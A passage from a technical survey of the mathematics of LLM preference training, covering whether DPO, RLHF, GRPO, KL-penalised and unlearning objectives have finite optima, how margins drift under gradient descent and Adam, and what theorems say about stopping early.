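Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the case of unlimited data, where the loss contains the true preference probabilities instead of individual labels. They assume that the two responses in each pair are independent samples from a distribution that gives every response a nonzero probability. Their Proposition 27 states that DPO then has exactly one optimal policy.

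The proof shows that the loss is strictly convex once the free constant is fixed. This means there is at most one optimum, but not that one exists. For example, ln(1 + e^(−m)) is strictly convex and has no minimum. The proposition allows preference probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, and it fails for two responses when one is always preferred to the other (P = 1). The result is correct if all preference probabilities between different responses lie strictly between 0 and 1, because every response then has some wins against every other, which satisfies Ford's condition.

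A unique optimum can still depend on how developers sampled the responses. Chen and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is the same for every sampling distribution only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time and B to C 80 per cent of the time, but are evenly divided between A and C. No set of rewards fits all three preferences. With β = 1, a uniform reference policy and uniform sampling, the optimal policy produces A 2.3 times as often as C. If B makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses, with A and C at 49 per cent each, the ratio drops to 1.05. Collecting more labels under the same sampling scheme doesn't remove the difference.

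### When DPO matches reward maximisation

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the reference policy is good enough. The optimal RLHF policy has log-odds for the winner against the loser of

ln(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) + (r(w) − r(l))/β.

Yang and colleagues require this quantity to be positive for every pair, so that the optimal RLHF policy favours the response that people prefer. They state in Theorem 3.5 that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds.

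This condition is stricter than the one that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues need. Suppose the reference produces the loser 20 times as often as the winner, which is a log-odds of about −3. Let the true reward gap be 1 and β be 0.5. The reward adds 2 to the log-odds, which brings them to −1, so the optimal RLHF policy still produces the loser 2.7 times as often as the winner, and Yang and colleagues' condition fails. But with unlimited labels, DPO has the same optimum. People prefer the winner with probability σ(1), or 0.73, so the best margin is 1, and DPO also ends at a log-odds of −3 + 1/0.5 = −1. Developers can use the condition to check whether the shared optimum favours the winner, but the two methods can have the same optimum without it.

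DPO and RLHF give different results when the pair has only one label. DPO's margin then grows without limit and the policy eventually favours the winner, while RLHF's margin, with a reward gap of 1, stays at −1. Yang and colleagues' description of DPO as maximising the winner's advantage relative to the reference fits this case. But with one label the results differ for any reference policy, including one that meets Yang and colleagues' condition.

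Their analysis also shows that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still favours the losing response. In the example, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.20 before the policy produces the two responses equally often. Yang and colleagues warn that policies can get stuck favouring the losing response because the gradient weakens. For this pair, however, the weight σ(−m) falls only from 0.5 to 0.18 by the time the two responses are equally likely, which slows training but doesn't trap the policy.

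### Which assumptions real datasets meet

The positive results require wins in both directions, which data with one pair and one label per prompt lack. Hu and colleagues give two public datasets from the AI company Anthropic as examples of such data, one on helpfulness and harmlessness and one of attempts to provoke harmful answers. Fisch and colleagues also expect each pair to have one annotation in practice, or a few at most.

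It is reasonable to assume that people's preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, but if a pair has only one label, its observed frequency is 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.8, the observed frequency is off by 0.8 or 0.2. Adding a million new prompts with one label each doesn't reduce this error for any pair. To analyse a modified method, Yang and colleagues assume that the largest such error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a dataset of N samples. That would require the additional labels to go to pairs already in the dataset.

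A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so any real dataset omits almost all possible responses. A sampler that gives every response some probability satisfies Chen and colleagues' assumption when data are unlimited, but not with a real dataset. Collecting labels therefore helps less with underdetermination than with infinite margins. Repeated labels can make some margins finite, but they provide no information about responses outside the dataset.

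The negative results also assume that each response has its own parameter, which isn't true of real models. Fisch and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that policies can have billions of parameters, far more than there are preference pairs. A much weaker assumption is enough for infinite margins. The winner and the loser share the prompt and any opening text up to the first token where they differ. At that position, the same softmax produces both tokens' probabilities, so its denominator cancels from their ratio. Raising the gap between the two logits by g, with everything else unchanged, raises the margin by exactly βg. If a network can widen this one gap for every pair while the other token probabilities stay within fixed bounds, all the margins can grow without limit. That is plausible for a large model trained on one pair per prompt, though none of these theorems proves it for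 an actual network.

Shared parameters weaken the corollary more than they weaken the result about infinite margins. A change that makes a loser less likely also changes the probabilities of similar responses, including the winner and text outside the dataset, so a real network may not be able to reach every policy that the corollary counts as optimal. The DPO loss still doesn't distinguish between the optimal policies that the network can reach, so which one it learns depends on the network and the path of training.

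## Proofs about maximising reward and raising or lowering likelihood

Developers also train language models without preference pairs. They may score each response with a reward model or a program that checks whether the answer is right, and train the policy to score highly. They may also train on single texts, raising the likelihood of good ones and lowering the likelihood of unwanted ones. Most of these objectives lack a finite optimum too.

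### Reward without a penalty

For one prompt, the expected reward is Σ π(y)r(y), which is linear in the policy. Moving one percentage point of probability from a response with reward 0 to a response with reward 1 adds 0.01, however little probability the first response has left. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Unless every response has the same reward, this policy gives some responses zero probability, so it lies on the boundary of the probability simplex.

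Take two responses worth 1 and 0, and let z be the gap between their logits. Gradient ascent changes each logit at the rate π(y)(r(y) − J), where J is the current expected reward. If p is the probability of the better response, the gap grows at the rate 2p(1 − p). Starting from z = 0, this gives

z + (e^z − e^(−z))/2 = t,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The probability of the worse response is 0.064 at t = 10, 0.0052 at t = 100 and 0.00050 at t = 1,000, or about 1/(2t). The decline slows because the error falls at a rate proportional to its own square.

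*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves the same pattern for K responses with rewards between 0 and 1. If training starts with equal probabilities for all responses and uses step size 2/5, the shortfall in expected reward after n steps is at most 5K²/n. For large enough n, the shortfall is also at least Δ²/(6n), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards.

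If several responses are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the optimum is also not unique. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) states that the optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct response, but its proof shows only that such a policy is one of many optima.

How the probability is split then depends on the training method. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each sampled response's reward with the average for its group. In an idealised model with a separate logit for each kind of solution, the probability of the correct solution that starts out most likely tends to 1. This happens because, at the rate given above, the logits of more likely correct solutions rise faster. For example, if two correct responses have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 and a wrong one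 has 0.4, the correct responses' logits rise at rates of 0.16 and 0.08, so the gap between them widens.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, get a different result for GRPO, where the probabilities of correct responses stay in their initial ratios except for random drift. In their model of training, the rate at which a response's logit changes has no factor π(y), so the logits of responses with equal rewards change at the same rate.

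### Low entropy and small gradients

A policy's entropy is the average of −ln π(y) over its own responses. It is 0.693 for an even choice between two responses, and it approaches 0 as the probability of one response approaches 1. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy.

The bound has a short proof when the policy chooses among whole responses with rewards between 0 and 1. Let the most likely response have probability 1 − δ. Each response y contributes a component π(y)(r(y) − J) to the gradient, where J is the expected reward, and these components sum to zero. The most likely response can't be in both the positive and the negative group, so one group has total probability at most δ, and its components add up to at most δ in size. The other group has the same total size, so the gradient's length is at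 most 2δ. No response has probability above 1 − δ, so the entropy is at least −ln(1 − δ), which is at least δ. The gradient's length is therefore at most twice the entropy.

Late in a run, a nearly deterministic policy therefore learns slowly, even if its most likely response is a bad one. With rewards of 1 and 0, a policy that chooses one of two responses 99.9 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.0079 and a gradient of length 0.0014, whether that response is the better or the worse one.

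Shen also shows that the remaining shortfall in reward is at most the length of the gradient divided by a factor proportional to the probability of the most likely optimal response. If that probability is tiny, a small gradient does not guarantee that the policy is close to optimal. Mei and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. From 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it first moves towards the second-best response and needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

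Real runs estimate the gradient from samples, which makes learning late in training even harder. If a policy gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time, or the wrong one just as often, all the responses in a group of eight get the same reward 99.2 per cent of the time. Such a group gives GRPO no reward signal, and an optimiser that enlarges small gradients can't supply it.

### A KL penalty with finite rewards

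When rewards are finite, a KL penalty ensures that the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference policy can produce. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the optimal odds of the better response are e^(1/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty also changes where training ends up when the program that checks answers makes mistakes. Without the penalty, the expected reward is linear in the share of right answers, so training leads to all right answers if the checker accepts those more often, and to all wrong answers if it accepts wrong ones more often. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of this process, that any positive penalty weight β leads instead to a single equilibrium with both right and wrong answers.

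Mei and colleagues prove that training can approach an interior optimum exponentially fast when the objective includes an entropy bonus. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the result to some problems with continuous choices.

But the exponential rate can be very low. In the two-response example, the logit gap z now grows at the rate 2p(1 − p)(1 − βz), which reaches zero at z = 1/β. Near this optimum, the remaining distance halves about every 1.8 units of t when β = 1, but only about every 76,000 units when β = 0.1. At t = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the gap is 6.7, compared with 10 at the optimum. So when β is small, the result of a run can depend on when it stops, even though a finite optimum exists.

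When every reward is 0 or 1, the optimal policy converges to the reference policy restricted to correct responses as β goes to zero, with their relative frequencies unchanged. The KL penalty determines these frequencies, which reward alone leaves undetermined. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a network may be unable to represent this policy. With a small β, the objective then favours whichever available policy is correct most often, almost regardless of how far it is from the reference. One extra percentage point of correct answers offsets 0.1 of KL divergence at β = 0.1, and 10 at β = 0.001.

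### Heavy-tailed rewards

Putting the optimal policy into the penalised objective gives the best attainable value,

β ln E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. For rewards of 1 and 0, this is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. If rewards have no upper limit, the average inside the logarithm can be infinite, and the objective is then unbounded.

Whether the best value is finite depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. If rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best value is 1/(2β), which is finite for every positive β. If the probability of a reward above x is e^(−x), the best value is finite only when β is greater than 1. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a high reward falls more slowly than any exponential, the best value is infinite for every β.

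*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Suppose the reference produces a reward above x with probability x^(−3), for every x ≥ 1. Rewards above a million then have probability 10^(−18). A policy that raises this probability to 10^(−4), and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains about 100 or more in expected reward at a KL divergence of 0.003. Raising the probability of rewards above a billion to 10^(−7) instead also gains about 100 or more, at a divergence of 0.0000045.

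Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, some policies have unlimited expected reward while their utility stays close to the reference policy's. Training will not necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow without limit, possibly along with utility.

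Kwa and colleagues also prove that, when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided utility has no upper limit. The optimal policy weights each response by exp((utility + error)/β), which splits into separate factors for utility and error. However, the theorem needs a stronger condition than light tails. With the tail e^(−x), for example, no optimal policy exists when β is 1 or less. Kwa and colleagues also note that errors don't seem to be independent of utility in practice.

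A real language model has a maximum response length, and so finitely many responses, which means an optimum exists for every positive β. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat rewards as effectively heavy-tailed if they take large enough values and fit a heavy-tailed distribution over their range. The optimum can still be a bad policy, because a response with reference probability q can receive most of the policy's probability once its reward exceeds the others' by more than about β ln(1/q). At β = 0.1, a response with reference probability e^(−100) needs a reward lead of about 10.

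Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such rewards in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one reward model scored highly. The best they found scored only 1.9 above the chat model's average, and its log-probability was about −1,340. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would add about 0.02 to the expected reward and 13 to the KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so higher scores may exist.

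In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the expected reward for a class of heavy-tailed distributions. The class excludes power laws such as x^(−3), but Hölder's inequality gives a finite limit there too if the order of the divergence is above 1.5. However, the optimal policy gives zero probability to every response whose reward is below a certain threshold. If any response falls below it, the optimum is again on the boundary, which a softmax policy can't reach. To test the method on heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang, Li and colleagues had to create such rewards by raising a reward model's scores to powers as high as 10.

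The KL penalty can also be weak without heavy tails. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies reference policies that imitate a trusted policy by Bayesian prediction. In unfamiliar situations, such an imitator is uncertain and gives many unusual actions a modest probability q. The penalty does little to discourage those actions because ln(1/q) is small.

### Raising the likelihood of given texts

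Supervised fine-tuning minimises −ln π(y) for a target response y. The loss is zero only when π(y) = 1, so with one target per prompt the optimum is on the boundary. If only two responses are possible and z is the target's logit minus the other's, the loss equals

−ln π(y) = ln(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the loss for a single preference label, with the logit gap in place of the margin.

When a prompt has several different target responses, the optimal gaps between their logits are finite. If a fraction f(y) of the targets are response y, the average loss is the entropy of f plus the forward KL divergence KL(f‖π), which is lowest at π = f. If three targets out of four are response A and the fourth is B, the best policy produces A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent, a logit gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. But it gives every other response probability zero, so the optimum is still on the boundary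 of the set of distributions over all responses. The loss levels off at 0.562 while the logits of the other responses keep falling relative to those of A and B.

Unlike the DPO loss, this objective has a unique best policy for each prompt in the data. That policy matches the frequencies of the targets, regardless of how good the responses outside the data are.

### Lowering the likelihood of unwanted texts

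Developers sometimes want a trained model to forget particular texts, such as private or copyrighted ones. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses supervised training and minimises ln π(y) for each unwanted text y. This objective has no lower bound, and its gradient with respect to the text's logit is 1 − π(y), which grows towards 1 as the text becomes less likely.

Common additions to an objective that lowers the likelihood of a response y don't make it bounded. A likelihood loss on texts that the model should keep can stay finite while ln π(y) falls towards −∞. A reverse KL penalty on the same prompt also fails, because removing y entirely adds at most −ln(1 − π_ref(y)) to the divergence. The same penalty gives reward maximisation a finite optimum only because removing a low-reward response yields a finite gain.

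Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derive a bounded loss from DPO. They treat the unwanted text as the loser of a preference pair and drop the winner's term, which leaves a margin of −β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Putting this into the logistic loss and multiplying by 2/β gives

(2/β) ln(1 + (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β).

The ratio is positive for all finite logits, so the loss is too. The loss approaches zero as π(y) goes to zero, so its infimum is zero, which no finite logits attain. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) thus replaces an unbounded objective with one that is bounded below but still has no finite optimum.

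The NPO gradient is the gradient of ln π(y) multiplied by the weight

2π(y)^β / (π(y)^β + π_ref(y)^β).

NPO's weight is 1 at the start, when the policy equals the reference, and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. When the text's probability is a hundredth of its reference value, the weight is 0.02 at β = 1 but still 0.77 at β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO's gradient approaches that of gradient ascent as β goes to zero. The starting loss is (2/β) ln 2, so the loss can also fall further when β is smaller.

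The table follows both methods on two responses that start out equally likely, one of them unwanted. It shows how far the unwanted response's logit falls below the other's.

| Method | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 199 | 1,999 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 13 | 37 | 60 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 |

Zhang and colleagues analyse logistic regression with nearly orthogonal inputs and no more texts to forget than parameters. They prove that the distance from the starting model grows without limit under both gradient ascent and NPO. It grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

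Both losses also leave the rest of the policy undetermined, because they depend only on the probability of the unwanted text. A policy that replaces that text with a sensible answer has the same loss as one that replaces it with gibberish.

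## Proofs about the speed and direction of drift

When a loss has no minimum, gradient descent keeps changing the parameters for as long as it runs. On separable data, theorems give the speed and direction of this drift.

### How fast a margin grows

When training acts directly on the margin of one labelled pair, the margin grows at the rate dm/dt = σ(−m). Integrating this from m = 0 gives the formula used earlier, m + e^m = t + 1, where t is the number of steps times the step size. At large t the exponential term dominates, so the margin is close to ln t and the loss is close to 1/t. The margin is 4.6 at t = 100 and 9.2 at t = 10,000, so training for a hundred times as long only doubles the margin.

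Under DPO, when the margin is m, the policy's log-odds for the winner against the loser have risen by m/β. If training acts on these log-odds, the margin obeys m + e^m = β²t + 1. One factor of β comes from the gradient, and the other from the definition of the margin. The table shows the rise in the log-odds.

| | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 46 |

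With the smaller β, the policy starts more slowly and ends up much further from the reference.

With many pairs, the margins affect each other. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive the equation for single-token responses and fixed prompt features g(x):

dm_j/dt ∝ β² Σ_i σ(−m_i)·(v_j·v_i)·(g(x_j)·g(x_i)),

where v_i has 1 at the winning token, −1 at the losing token and 0 elsewhere. Two prompts with similar features and the same preferred answer speed each other up. If their preferred answers are reversed, they slow each other down.

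Suppose 100 pairs have identical features and another pair has features orthogonal to theirs. If the lone pair's margin m satisfies m + e^m = t + 1, the group's margin satisfies m + e^m = 100t + 1. At t = 10, the lone pair's margin is 2.2 and the group's is 6.9.

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) reports that in DPO training on five behaviours, the weights changed faster for behaviours that were easier to distinguish. The paper's theorem gives only an upper limit on the change, so only the measurements support this difference.

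### The maximum-margin direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove where the parameters go when each margin is a weighted sum of features, θ·d. With a small enough fixed step size,

θ(t) = θ̂ ln t + ρ(t),

where θ̂ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t. The length of θ therefore grows without limit, while its direction converges to that of θ̂. This is the maximum-margin direction: among all vectors of length 1, it makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The limit is the same for every starting point.

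Only the pairs whose margin under θ̂ is exactly 1 determine θ̂. They are the support vectors, or support pairs in preference data. Removing any other pair leaves θ̂ unchanged because each pair's contribution to the gradient has the weight σ(−m), which is close to e^(−m) at large margins and so is about 150 times smaller at a margin of 10 than at 5. In typical data, a support pair's weight eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, so the sum of its weights over training grows like ln t. If a pair's margin under θ̂ is 2, its weight falls like 1/t², so the sum stays finite.

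The direction converges much more slowly than the loss, so any run of practical length stops well before the direction settles. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the final direction typically shrinks like 1/ln t, while the loss falls like 1/t. For example, if two pairs have difference vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3), the maximum-margin solution is (1, 1/3), so the first weight should end up three times the second. But the second weight initially grows three times as fast, because its vector is longer. The ratio of first to second is 0.64 at t = 1, 2.0 at t = 100, 2.4 at t = 10,000 and 2.6 at t = 1,000,000, when the total loss is about a millionth.

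### DPO as a maximum-margin problem

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, carry the theorem over to DPO. They approximate each margin by its first-order change around the starting weights:

m_i ≈ Φ_i·Δθ, with Φ_i = β(∇ ln π(w_i) − ∇ ln π(l_i)).

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and the gradients are taken at the start of training. There is no constant term because DPO starts at the reference policy, where every margin is 0. The loss is that of logistic regression on the vectors Φ_i. If some Δθ gives every pair a positive margin, the direction of Δθ converges to the maximum-margin direction during training.

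In continuous time, the update is exactly Σ A_i Φ_i, where A_i is the running total of pair i's weight σ(−m_i). The theory predicts that support pairs will hold a growing share of the total. Sasaki and Sato measured the share held by the top tenth of 1,000 pairs, which would be 10 per cent if all pairs had equal totals. They trained the GPT-2 models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the larger models on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4.

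| Model | Epoch 1 | Middle reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

They did not run this test on Gemma-2-9B, the other large model in the study. The concentration is clear but partial. In the GPT-2 runs, the other nine-tenths of the pairs still account for 56 to 60 per cent of the total after 1,000 epochs. This is compatible with the theory, because the support pairs' totals grow only logarithmically.

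The jump in the large models is hard to reconcile with a running total, and the figures would make more sense if they covered each epoch separately. A pair's weight starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. With a running total, Llama's share could reach 41.8 per cent after two epochs only if the average weight in the first epoch was below 0.2, even if the top tenth of pairs had the maximum weight throughout the second epoch and all other pairs had none.

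Sasaki and Sato also prove that there are at most λ/γ² support pairs, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products Φ_i·Φ_j and γ is the smallest margin that the maximum-margin direction u, a unit vector, gives to any pair. For 100 pairs, they report that λ/γ² is 14.58 for GPT-2 Small and 11.33 for GPT-2 Medium, and conclude that at most 14 and 11 of the pairs, respectively, are support pairs.

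The inequality is correct, but it can never rule out any pairs. With n pairs, each u·Φ_i is at least γ, so the squares of these products sum to at least nγ². That sum is also at most λ, so λ/γ² is always at least n. For 100 pairs, the ratio can't be 14.58 or 11.33. The paper estimates γ from the training run, which can only raise the ratio. The measured concentration is therefore the only evidence that a few pairs dominate. The theory also allows every pair to be a support pair, which happens, for example, when the vectors Φ_i are orthogonal and equally long.

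The other part of their theory is about which weights change. When two responses open with the same tokens, the gradients for those tokens cancel in Φ_i. In all five models, more than 90 per cent of the entries in a representative Φ_i were near zero, compared with 4 to 20 per cent for supervised fine-tuning on the winning response. Sasaki and Sato assume this sparsity in their theorem rather than deriving it, and note that it may disappear when the two responses have nothing in common. Scale may also explain part of the difference, because Φ_i includes a factor of β that the supervised gradient lacks. The same factor affects their finding that DPO's update for one task interferes with a second task 11 to 35 times less than a supervised update does.

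A separate run on 100 pairs with GPT-2 Medium shows how far the policy can drift. The average gap between the log-probabilities of the winner and loser was 11.7 after one epoch, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. The gap grew faster than logarithmically, since logarithmic growth would add the same amount for every tenfold increase in training, and the gap grew by 42 over the first two tenfold increases and by 75 over the next one.

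### Limits of the linear approximation

The linear approximation holds only while the weights stay near their starting values, but the maximum-margin theorem applies only as they go to infinity. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) examines this conflict. As the scale of the initial weights increases, a network trained on squared error can follow its linear approximation for the whole run. With an exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, the known guarantee covers only a fixed length of time.

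They then study a simple multi-layer network in which each feature has its own chain of weights. If the starting scale is large enough and the support vectors meet a further condition, training first approaches the maximum-margin solution of the linear approximation, then later moves to another solution that relies on fewer features. In some of their simulations, the final behaviour appeared only at training losses far below 10^(−100). At ordinary scales and losses, the network matched neither limit. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that their approximation may not hold throughout DPO training of large models.

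Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid the approximation in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*. Their theorem covers networks whose output grows roughly like the M-th power of the weights' overall size, including some with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Once the training loss is small enough, the weights' size grows like (ln t)^(1/M), so the margins still grow roughly like ln t. The direction of the weights converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximum margin, which a direction can satisfy without having the largest margin. The theorem is for binary classifiers with exponential loss, and doesn't establish the same result for DPO on a transformer.

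### How Adam changes the drift

The direction of drift also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning, scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, when each step uses the whole dataset, maximises the smallest margin relative to the largest single weight rather than the length of the weight vector. For one pair with difference vector (3, 1), gradient descent moves the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, while Adam ends up moving them equally.

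Using one example per step can change Adam's direction again. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) construct datasets on which per-sample Adam converges to the same direction as gradient descent. On other data, its direction depends on the dataset and on Adam's settings.

Adam can also make the drift much faster. Baek and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, full-batch Adam eventually changes each weight by about the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient is. A margin that is linear in the weights then grows with the sum of the learning rates. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, a run a hundred times as long has about ten times the margin, whereas gradient descent doubled it in the earlier example. This analysis omits the small constant that practical versions of Adam add to avoid dividing by zero. Once gradients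 are small compared with that constant, the steps shrink too.

### A bag-of-words policy

Margins alone don't determine which responses gain probability. Fisch and colleagues work this out for a policy that ignores word order. Each token has one score, softmax turns the scores into token probabilities, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. All scores start at 0, and the winning and losing responses both have length n.

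Let Δ be the winner's token counts minus the loser's. Every step of gradient descent on this pair adds a positive multiple of Δ to the scores, so the scores are always τΔ, where τ grows without limit. Now let ŷ be the response that repeats the token with the largest entry in Δ, n times over. Writing c(w) for the winner's token counts,

ln π(w) − ln π(ŷ) = τ·(c(w)·Δ − n·max Δ).

The bracket is zero if every token in the winner has the largest entry in Δ, and negative otherwise. When it is negative, the winner's probability eventually goes to zero, and probability concentrates on strings made up of the most distinguishing tokens.

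Suppose the winner is "the film was good", the loser is "the film was bad", and the vocabulary contains only these five words. Each four-word string starts with a probability of 0.0016. At τ = 5, "good good good good" has a probability of 0.92 and the winner has a probability of 0.0000003. If β is 0.1, the margin is then 1 and the loss is still 0.31, so the policy can collapse long before the loss nears zero.

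The winner's probability, however, rises to 0.0022 before it falls. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on this probability never rises during training, but the bound starts at 1, so it can fall while the probability is rising.

### Why one stopping time does not suit every pair

The bracket in the formula tends to be more negative when the two responses are similar, because most of the winner's tokens then also appear in the loser and gain nothing. Unlike the pair in the film example, the winner "bright funny warm clever" and the loser "dull slow cold silly" have no words in common. If the vocabulary is just those eight words, every word in the winner has the largest entry in Δ, so the bracket is zero. The table shows the winner's probability when gradient descent trains a separate policy on each pair, with β = 1.

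| Time | Similar responses | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0.0016 | 0.00024 |
| t = 2 | 0.0022 | 0.00074 |
| t = 100 | 0.00017 | 0.0020 |
| t = 10,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.0031 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.0039 |

Stopping at t = 2 is nearly ideal for the similar pair, but leaves the distinct pair with less than a fifth of the probability it could reach. By t = 100, the similar pair's winner is about ten times less likely than at the start. Fisch and colleagues conclude that early stopping must trade off collapse on similar pairs against underfitting on distinct ones. Real policies do take word order into account. Their pairs also share parameters, which adds the differences in speed that Im and Li describe. A stopping time that gives an isolated pair a moderate margin can give a large cluster of similar prompts an extreme one.

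Validation loss and validation error can give different stopping times, so a validation set doesn't settle when to stop training. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. In their theory for linear models, the loss on any held-out example that the maximum-margin direction misclassifies grows like ln t, so a few mistakes can raise the average loss even as accuracy improves.

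They advise developers to track the error rate instead of the loss, because the rising loss reflects only the growing length of the weight vector. That is reasonable for a classifier, whose decisions depend only on the vector's direction. But a language model samples from its probabilities, which become more extreme as the vector grows. Its behaviour can therefore keep changing after its ranking of the pairs has settled.

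## What is proved about stopping early

When a loss has no minimum, someone has to decide when to stop training. The stopping time then limits how far the model moves from its starting point, which developers usually do with a penalty. Several recent theorems make this precise.

### One label, many annotators

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first of two responses, as did the only annotator who labelled the pair. A reward model trained on that label alone follows the formula used earlier, m + e^m = t + 1, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The table compares its loss on that label with its expected loss on labels from other people.

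| t | Margin | Loss on the training label | Expected loss on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4.4 | 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 | 0.543 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.010 | 0.924 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.001 | 1.381 |

Stopping at t = 4.4 gives the right margin, ln 4. After about t = 29, the model predicts other people's labels worse than it did before training, although its training loss is still falling. The best stopping time depends on what share of people agree with the label, which can't be known from a single label. It is t = 0.9 if the share is 60 per cent and t = 21 if it is 95 per cent. If the annotator sided with the minority, it would be best not to train on the pair.

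### How far training can travel

The number of steps T and the learning rate η together limit how far the weights can move. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, derive the limit from a single inequality. Let f be a smooth convex loss, θ₀ the starting weights and θ_T the weights after T steps of gradient descent. If η is small enough, then for every reference point z,

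f(θ_T) − f(z) ≤ (‖θ₀ − z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖²) / (2ηT).

The proof tracks the squared distance from the weights to z. Convexity and the small learning rate ensure that each step reduces this squared distance by at least 2η(f(θ_T) − f(z)). Adding up the T reductions gives the inequality. The proof doesn't require f to have a minimum, so the inequality holds for preference losses on separable data.

Taking the starting point itself as z gives

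‖θ_T − θ₀‖² ≤ 2ηT·(f(θ₀) − f(θ_T)).

If every margin starts at 0, a preference loss starts at 0.693 and can't fall below zero. The weights can therefore move at most 1.18·√(ηT) in T steps at learning rate η. At ηT = 100 the limit is 11.8, whatever the labels are. Doubling the learning rate raises the limit as much as doubling the number of steps.

This special case holds without a convex loss, as long as every step lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient. Gradient descent guarantees this on any smooth loss when the learning rate is small. The limit is loose, because on separable data the weights of a linear model eventually grow only like the logarithm of ηT.

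### Stopping compared with an L2 penalty

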